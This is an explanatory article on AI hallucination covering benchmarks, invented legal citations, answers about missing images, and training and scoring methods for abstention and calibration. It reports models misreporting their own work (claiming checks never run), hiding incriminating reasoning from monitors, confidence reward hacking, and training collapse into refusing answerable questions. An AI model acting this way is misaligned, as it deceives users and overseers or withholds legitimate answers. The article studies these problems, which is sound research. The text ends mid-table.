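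A more cautious model that got 40 questions right and 15 wrong, and declined 45, would have a hallucination rate of only 15/60, or 25 percent, but would give more wrong answers than Fable. Fable is the better choice for someone who wants as few false answers as possible on questions like these. But the hallucination rate is more relevant to whether claims follow the evidence, because it shows what a model does when it lacks the knowledge to answer. A low rate isn't a sign of knowledge, though, since a model that declined every question would score 0 percent. The third-lowest rate on the page, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

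Lucky guesses make the rate too low. Suppose that Fable had grounds for only 70 of its 79 correct answers and guessed the other 9. It would then have made unsupported claims on 21 of the 30 questions it had no grounds to answer, or 70 percent, but the benchmark's rate would still be 57 percent because the 9 lucky guesses count as correct answers.

Net scores have improved a great deal. When the benchmark was new, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable's 67 came on a harder test, since version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. But a model can raise its net score by learning more facts, even if it guesses just as often when it doesn't know the answer. Most benchmarks reward guessing, so they give developers little reason to discourage it.

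### The same word for different counts

OpenAI also publishes a much lower hallucination rate. Its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports rates of 4.2 percent for the new model and 12.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an internal hallucination benchmark. It also states that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. The two rates differ by about the same factor, so the benchmark probably measures models' claims about their own capabilities rather than general knowledge.

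Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI changed the two rates to 2 and 9.4 percent on the afternoon of the launch and kept changing them afterward. The company said its fixes made the numbers its best estimate of the released model's performance.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) measures factual errors in ordinary use by having another model, with web access, check answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. It reports the percentage of claims that contain an error and the percentage of answers that contain at least one major error. With web browsing, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate below 1 percent in five subjects, including law and finance.

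The difference between claims and answers matters because one answer can contain many claims. If 1 percent of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one wrong claim. These prompts also include many questions that are easy for models, whereas AA-Omniscience has removed such questions. A model could therefore do well on OpenAI's test and badly on AA-Omniscience.

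### Images that never arrived

A model can also lack grounds because the user's file is missing. In 2025, OpenAI removed all images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and recorded how often its models answered anyway. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) gives the results for o3 and GPT-5, and the system card for GPT-5.2 gives the later ones. "Strict format" means that the prompt limited the form of the reply, for example to a whole number.

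| Model | Answered without the image |
|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, lenient format | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.1, strict format | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2, lenient format | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, strict format | 88.8% |

OpenAI may have changed the test between the two reports, so the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is uncertain. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the strict prompts, where GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over admitting that it had no image. The strict prompts can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 when the format allowed it to say the image was missing.

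Other companies' models do the same. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images. All the frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of a kind common in model evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

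Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again without providing any images. Overall, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model could still diagnose cancer.

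Models often answer questions about missing images correctly. On six widely used benchmarks, four frontier models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy without the images. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with the images and 60 right without them. It would make 40 errors in the second test, but it had no visual evidence for any of its 100 answers.

The wording of the questions reveals a lot about the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

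*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training can leave a model answering without using the image. Such a model can come within I(A; V | Q) of the lowest possible training penalty. This quantity measures how much the image, V, reduces uncertainty about the answer, A, once the question, Q, is known. It is small when the answer is easy to predict from the question alone. If the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" for 95 percent of the X-rays in the training data, using the image can reduce the average penalty by at most 0.29 bits per question, compared with up to 1 bit if the answers are evenly divided.

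The same work describes an ordinary model that also answers when it receives a blank image, or a real image of the right type that isn't the one in question. The second mistake is harder for a user to notice, because there is a scan on the screen. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a system's answers with and without the image over many attempts, which would catch both mistakes. If the answers don't change much, they don't depend on the image.

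### Citations that don't support the claim

Search tools can supply the missing evidence, and citations let readers check it, but a citation supports a claim only if the source exists and backs the claim up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time even though they retrieved documents before answering. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so the share of answers with unsupported citations can be no higher than these figures. The tools tested are now more than a year old.

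Some invented citations reach court because lawyers and litigants fail to check them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026.

One of the earliest cases is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the opposing side questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and handed over supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record. The court held the lawyers responsible for ChatGPT's text because they had presented it as true.

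Charlotin's entry for the case lists ten items of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. Misrepresentations are probably more likely to escape notice, because someone has to read the cited case to find them, while a search of a legal database is enough to show that a case doesn't exist.

The list has tripled in less than ten months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90 percent of them from 2025. The company Vaquill reported that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

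These numbers can't be converted to rates, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Suppose lawyers prepared 10,000 filings with AI in one year and 5 percent, or 500, contained an invented case. If they prepared a million the next year and only 0.2 percent contained one, there would be 2,000. The list would grow fourfold even though the error rate fell by a factor of 25. Better detection would also make the list grow. So would more reporting, since the list is crowd-sourced, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin warns that it doesn't cover all fake citations. It also leaves out filings in which an unchecked AI citation happened to be correct.

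### Answers that change from day to day

All the figures so far come from single answers or from totals. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* examines what happens when people ask the same question repeatedly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks in 2026. For this first report, its staff marked several chatbots' answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

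The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. They also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. In a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

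If a chatbot's answer about voter ID changes overnight while the rules stay the same, the answer isn't tracking the rules, and a person who asks only once has no way to notice.

Full Fact's criteria of consistency and timeliness need to be read together, because a chatbot that repeated last year's benefit rates every day would be consistent but wrong. The report covers only 22 chosen questions, so it is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them.

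### Checks that never happened

Agents that write software or search the web also make claims about their own work, such as "I ran the tests and they all pass." That claim is unsupported if the agent never ran the tests, even if they would have passed.

OpenAI counts these claims as deception, which covers any answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. It reports the following rates for two models from late 2025.

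| Situation | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions that need browsing, with a browsing tool that returns errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Samples of real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The first two rows come from tests designed to provoke failures, so they don't show how often the models misreport their work in normal use. Some of the failures in the first row also came from GPT-5.2's tendency to write the whole program from scratch when a task didn't match the code it was supposed to work on. OpenAI regards this as a good-faith attempt rather than a false claim of success.

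The last row is closer to everyday use but covers more than invented checks. It includes false statements about which tools the model ran and what they returned, invented facts and citations, and answers that sound more certain than the model's reasoning. Even a rate of 1.6 percent would mean 16,000 such answers per million.

Newer models do better on tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, including false claims about completed actions and verification. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the models had a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't show how common the problem still is, since a fourfold reduction could be from 40 to 10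 percent or from 4 to 1 percent. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives its models in its own products to prevent such behaviour.

OpenAI obtained the figures for real traffic by having monitors read the models' written reasoning, which works only if the reasoning reveals the problem. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so this method could miss more false reports from Astra.

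Better evidence is often available for checking claims about actions. The software that runs an agent can keep a log of every command, and a reviewer can compare the log with the agent's report. If the agent says all the tests pass but the log contains no test run, the claim was unsupported.

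## Can models be trained to hold back claims they cannot support?

Most benchmarks give a language model a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says so when it doesn't know. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so the scoring influences how released models behave.

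### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. The grader accepts at least one of finitely many possible responses, so at least one must have some chance of being right. Giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

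The table shows how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8 percent right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2 percent. Only about one in ten of GPT-5-mini's additional answers were right, so withholding them before was justified.

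Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

### The threshold rule

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L and abstaining scores 0. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

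p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). C. K. Chow published this kind of rule in 1970. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75 percent. A model that is 60 percent sure expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50 percent, and a penalty of 9 gives 90 percent.

The best penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the answer could do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question itself. A model can then use the stated penalty to decide whether to guess or hold back, as students do in exams with different marking schemes.

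They tried this on SimpleQA with four frontier models. They also tested a simple check to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, stated in the question |
|---|---|---|
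| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it after applying the penalty. This is true even if nobody tells the model about the penalty. With an unstated penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

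The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They gave eleven frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10 percent of questions wrong loses an average of about ten points per question, while a correct answer earns only one.

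### Asking for confidence before an answer

A more elaborate prompt can help. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence and told them they would score +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only above 70 percent confidence. The prompt also included five principles based partly on the knowledge norm of assertion, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence".

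Whenever the model abstained, they made it give its best guess anyway, so that they could count the correct answers it had withheld. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure facts. The last column is the share of all correct answers, including forced guesses, that the model gave without being forced.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Correct answers kept |
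|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain question | 96.3% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Say "I don't know" if unsure | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

When simply allowed to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its correct answers, and Llama gave almost no answers. I-CALM kept most of the correct answers, but the answers it kept were still often wrong. For GPT-5 mini, a program that ranked answers by stated confidence and kept as many as I-CALM did slightly better, with 32.3 percent wrong.

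GPT-5 mini also didn't seem to use the payoffs to calculate whether to answer. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for errors from 1 to 100, the proportion of wrong answers rose only from 41.8 to 42.5 percent. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that proportion to 28.5 percent. A correct answer earned only 1, so a model that maximised its score would then have abstained every time, but GPT-5 mini still gave 68 percent of its correct answers.

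Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model has to be trained to show some caution by default.

### Training on examples of refusal

The most direct method is to train the model on examples of refusing to answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the model answer each training question 256 times. If none of the answers was correct, they replaced that question's answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on all the questions.

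This test for what a model knows is lenient. A model that guessed dates uniformly at random would guess a stranger's birthday correctly at least once in 256 attempts about half the time, since 1 − (364/365)^256 is 0.50. In those cases, the procedure would label the birthday as known and train the model to state it.

The method can also make models too cautious. The table gives Wei and colleagues' averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions, answered without search. They trained the models in the last two rows with reinforcement learning.

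| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Examples of refusal | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Separate score for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model trained on examples of refusal declined about as many questions as the model in the last row, but it gave far fewer correct answers and more wrong ones.

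### Rewarding abstention

In the last row, a correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training software samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If most of the answers are correct, an abstention is below average and becomes less likely. The same reward can therefore train a model to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong and to answer those it usually gets right. When abstentions and errors both score −1, as in the third row, training doesn't favor one over the other.

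Compared with rewarding only correct answers, this method lowered the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points and the rate of correct answers by about 6. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The method worked less well on questions that require linking several facts. On one such set, the model got 8.2 percent right and 16.0 percent wrong, which is a worse score than declining every question if each error loses a point.

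Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty when training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 1, the model declined 60 percent of the hard puzzles but only 10 percent of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from 15 percent to below 2 percent. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

They also trained a larger model on competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 reduced its wrong answers from 11.4 to 6.25 percent and lowered its correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75 percent, but the model declined 34 percent of the problems and solved only about 63 percent, down from 89 percent. It lost about three correct answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile only where errors have serious consequences.

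A single model that adjusts to the penalty would be more convenient than a separate model for each one. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with the penalty stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

### When a model learns to refuse everything

The refusals at a penalty of 20 show a more general danger, which is that training can make a model refuse questions it can answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. On 500 easy questions outside the training data, the model's median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. Yet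 when the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time.

The hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from those questions and changed nothing else, the model kept answering the easy ones. Errors on hard questions had made it less likely to answer in general, even when the questions were easy.

Che and colleagues show why the usual penalty for straying too far from the original model can fail to keep a model from almost never answering. If a is the probability that the model answers, the push from the reward contains the factor a(1 − a), and so does the pull back towards the original model. The factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, both effects are nearly zero and the model gets stuck. Its average reward rises from below zero to zero,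 which looks like progress on a training chart. A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 to recover.

A common way of computing the reward signal can also distort the penalty for wrong answers. Many systems subtract the group's average score from each response's score, then divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven of eight responses are abstentions and one is an answer, that answer counts as +2.65 if correct and −2.65 if wrong, however large the intended penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is more than 82 percent sure, but in such groups the effective threshold is 50 percent.

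Wei and colleagues avoided the collapse. They used a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50 percent, and their training questions may not have met the conditions for collapse. But *KARL* (2026) reports an "abstention trap" with the same rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, the model learned to abstain mainly from groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, which drove it to refuse before it had learned to answer correctly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for answers, instead sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. The basic reward is 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, so it is smaller on questions the model can probably answer.

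### Scoring stated confidence

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and applying a threshold only when people use it. The reward then has to make honest confidence pay. Let q be the stated confidence, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier reward is −(q − a)². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

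−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model does best by stating q = p, which makes the first term zero. Suppose its answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. Its expected reward is −0.24 if it states 60 percent, −0.33 if it states 90 percent and −0.40 if it claims certainty. Rewards with this property are called proper scoring rules. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and a would not be proper, because the average penalty would be 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.48 for honestly stating 60 percent.

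Under the Brier reward alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. If the model's stated confidence equals p, its chance of being right, the expected total is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Adding a point does not work with every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, given with honest confidence, has an expected total of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit such gaps on practical datasets, which it calls confidence reward hacking.

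Under the threshold rule, a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and abstaining scores nothing, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, its average score over all values of t from 0 to 1 is half of Damani and colleagues' combined reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its Brier reward by averaging over thresholds in this way. Training on this reward therefore prepares a model for every level of stakes at once.

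Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text. They sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the proportion of correct answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
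| Correctness plus Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier reward made the model almost perfectly calibrated on the kind of question it was trained on and lowered its accuracy by less than one point. On other kinds of question, its stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. When asked the same question repeatedly, it sometimes gave incompatible answers whose confidences added up to more than 100 percent.

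### Learned abstention against a separate check

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (October 2026) compared training a model to abstain with leaving it unchanged and checking its answers in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They tested Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, using the scoring rule that gives 1 − t, −t or 0.

For the first approach, they tried four versions of reinforcement learning, running each three times. For the second, they had the original model answer 2,000 questions four times each and trained a copy, the selector, to predict which of the 8,000 answers were correct. They adjusted the selector's predictions using 500 other questions, then released an answer only if its predicted chance of being correct was above the threshold. They also tested a simpler filter, in which they asked the original model whether each answer was true and adjusted its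 probabilities in the same way.

The table averages the two thresholds. All the adjustments came from TriviaQA, so NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, tests whether they carry over.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
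| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave more answers than the filter and got a smaller proportion of them wrong. Most of the extra answers came at the 85 percent threshold, where the filter released only two answers out of 2,000. Reinforcement learning made the model far more selective than telling it the threshold did, but the differences between the four versions were too inconsistent to show which was best.

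Terven and colleagues point out that a model trained with reinforcement learning learns nothing about the stakes unless it sometimes abstains. If every response in a group is an answer, changing t lowers all the scores by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but its probabilities were too high. At the 85 percent threshold, a third of the answers it released were wrong, and any error rate above 15 percent loses points.

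Some of these "errors" were correct answers that the grading software marked wrong because they did not exactly match a listed answer. A review of 150 responses found 40 such cases. Correcting them brought the selector's NQ-Open score to about −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. A reward that depends on the same kind of grading penalizes a model for some of its correct answers.

### Confident errors and missing grounds

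A confidence threshold can't catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a filter that blocked answers with too little support. The filter averaged three measures: how often repeated answers agreed, how stable the answer was when the question was reworded, and how many of its words came from the supplied text. On ten questions where two sources contradicted each other, the filter let GPT-4o answer seven, though the model should have abstained on all ten. The model had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, in words that appeared in the text. Instructing the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all of these errors, but also made it decline one of ten answerable questions. The test was small and the models are old, but agreement between repeated answers can't reveal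 a consistent mistake in newer models either.

A model's stated confidence may also reflect its willingness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then asked them in a separate step whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models that didn't write out reasoning, the ratings generally predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Ratings on a labelled scale separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the token probabilities. Training with the Brier reward ties confidence to correctness, so it might fix this mismatch, at least on questions like those in the training data.

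But even a model whose confidence is perfectly accurate can lack grounds for a claim. In the lottery with 2,000 tickets, the threshold rule lets a model state outright that a ticket will lose for any penalty below 1,999, although the odds provide no evidence about the draw itself.

A model that ignores a patient's X-ray has the same problem. If 95 percent of a hospital's X-rays show no fracture, the model can reply "no fracture, 95 percent confident" every time. A confidence threshold of 90 percent then lets through all its reports, including those for patients with broken bones. The combined reward favours using the image only slightly, since a model that reads every image correctly earns 1 per question and the model that ignores them earns 0.95², or about 0.90.

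## Would a separate record of beliefs and reasons solve the problem?

A report that reads "no fracture, 95 percent confident" doesn't show whether the model used the X-ray. One proposed remedy is a belief store, a record kept outside the model's weights that lists the claims a system accepts, along with the strength, source or reasons for each. The model still writes the text, but the store determines what the system may state as true. If the only reason listed for "no fracture" is that most patients at the hospital have none, a radiologist can see that the claim isn't based on the X-ray. If a listed scan turns out to belong to another patient, software can find and withdraw every claim that relied on it. A truth signal inside the weights doesn't allow either of these checks because it doesn't include reasons.

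### Storing each belief with its reasons

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores beliefs together with the reasons for them. The system currently accepts a belief, and marks it "in", if at least one of its reasons holds. Otherwise the belief is "out". A reason holds if every belief it relies on is in, but it can also require some other belief to be out. This allows for default assumptions, such as trusting a conference programme unless the organisers have withdrawn it.

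Suppose the store contains "Kalai was born on 14 October" with two reasons, a conference programme and a biography that both give the date. Another entry, "Kalai's star sign is Libra", relies on the birthday. If the organisers withdraw the programme, both entries stay in because the biography still supports the birthday. If the biographer then retracts the date too, both entries go out. "Out" means only that no reason for the belief remains, so the system doesn't conclude that Kalai was born on some other day.

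Language models without such a record often fail at the first of these steps, as Park and colleagues found.

A truth maintenance system also has to exclude circular reasons. If belief in the birthday rested only on the programme, and trust in the programme rested only on its having the right birthday, each belief would support the other with no outside evidence for either. An agent built on a language model can create a circle like this by saving a guess to its memory and later treating it as a source.

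Doyle's design follows what philosophers call the foundations approach, in which a rational agent holds a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. In the rival coherence approach, where a belief came from doesn't matter as long as the belief fits the agent's others, and the agent changes as few beliefs as possible when it learns something new. The foundations approach is closer to what most people mean by justification, but someone has to enter the reasons as well as the beliefs, and the program has no way to check whether those reasons are good.

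### BeliefBank

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) attached a store of beliefs to Macaw, a question-answering model with fewer than a billion parameters. Their system mostly follows the coherence approach. Each entry has a sentence, a verdict of true or false, and a weight from 0 to 1, which is Macaw's confidence in its answer. Rules connect the entries, and breaking a rule adds a penalty. Overruling one of Macaw's answers adds a penalty equal to that answer's weight. A program called a constraint solver then looks for the set of verdicts with the lowest total penalty.

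Suppose Macaw answers yes to "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9 and yes to "a swallow is a fish" with confidence 0.6. The rule that nothing is both a bird and a fish requires two entries, "if it is a bird, it is not a fish" and the reverse, each with a penalty of 1.0.

| Verdicts | Penalty for broken rules | Penalty for overruled answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and fish | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
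| Bird, not fish | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fish, not bird | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The solver therefore changes "a swallow is a fish" to false. (The real system first rescales Macaw's confidences by a factor tuned on separate data.) In larger belief stores, other beliefs help settle such conflicts. Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate, and the solver changed "a pine is a vertebrate" to false because rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have contradicted "a pine is a tree" and several other entries.

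The system also adds stored beliefs to later questions. Macaw wrongly answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but answered no when the system put "a swallow is not a fish" in front of the question.

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants. On its own, Macaw labelled about 98 percent of the true statements as true, but only about 54 percent of the statements it labelled true were correct. Its errors included labelling "a poodle is a bathroom" as true. The solver alone raised the F1 score, which combines those two percentages, by 17 points, and adding the feedback brought the gain to 18. With the solver, the store's contents satisfied about 95 percent of the rules that applied to them, compared with roughly 74 percent for Macaw alone.

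This is a large gain, but the test favoured the method. People had selected the rules from a public database, so the solver added knowledge that Macaw lacked or had not used. Kassner and colleagues also labelled only some of the statements by hand and inferred the remaining labels from the same rules, so an answer that fit the rules was more likely to count as correct.

A smaller experiment shows the value of a store that people can read. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected the wrong entries, about six on average. By the end, F1 score and consistency had each risen 2 points more than the corrections alone accounted for.

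BeliefBank doesn't record where its beliefs came from. If someone discredited a document that Macaw had learned from, nothing in the store would show which entries to withdraw.

### Recording where a claim came from

*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) adds sources and a log of revisions. The software around the model labels each claim by the route that produced it, so the model doesn't have to identify the source of its answer. The software also estimates confidence both from the probabilities of the answer's tokens and from how often eight further attempts give the same answer, then uses the lower figure. The source and the confidence determine the wording. An assertion stands for about 90 percent confidence, a light hedge for 60 and a heavy hedge for 30.

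| Source of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Decline | Heavy hedge | Assert |
| A retrieved document | Heavy hedge | Light hedge | Assert |
| Inference from another claim | Decline | Heavy hedge | Light hedge |
| The user | Heavy hedge | Light hedge | Light hedge |

A system like this would probably have declined to give Kalai's birthday, since the three dates from DeepSeek-V3 didn't agree.

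The system accepts a user's correction to a stored belief if its confidence in the belief is below 0.75 or if a small collection of documents supports the correction. Otherwise it keeps the belief and logs the refusal.

Cochinescu first checked the system on an artificial model with built-in errors, then on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small real model, in 120 conversations about 60 countries and their capitals. The table compares versions of the system on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

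| Version | Questions answered with a confident falsehood |
|---|---|
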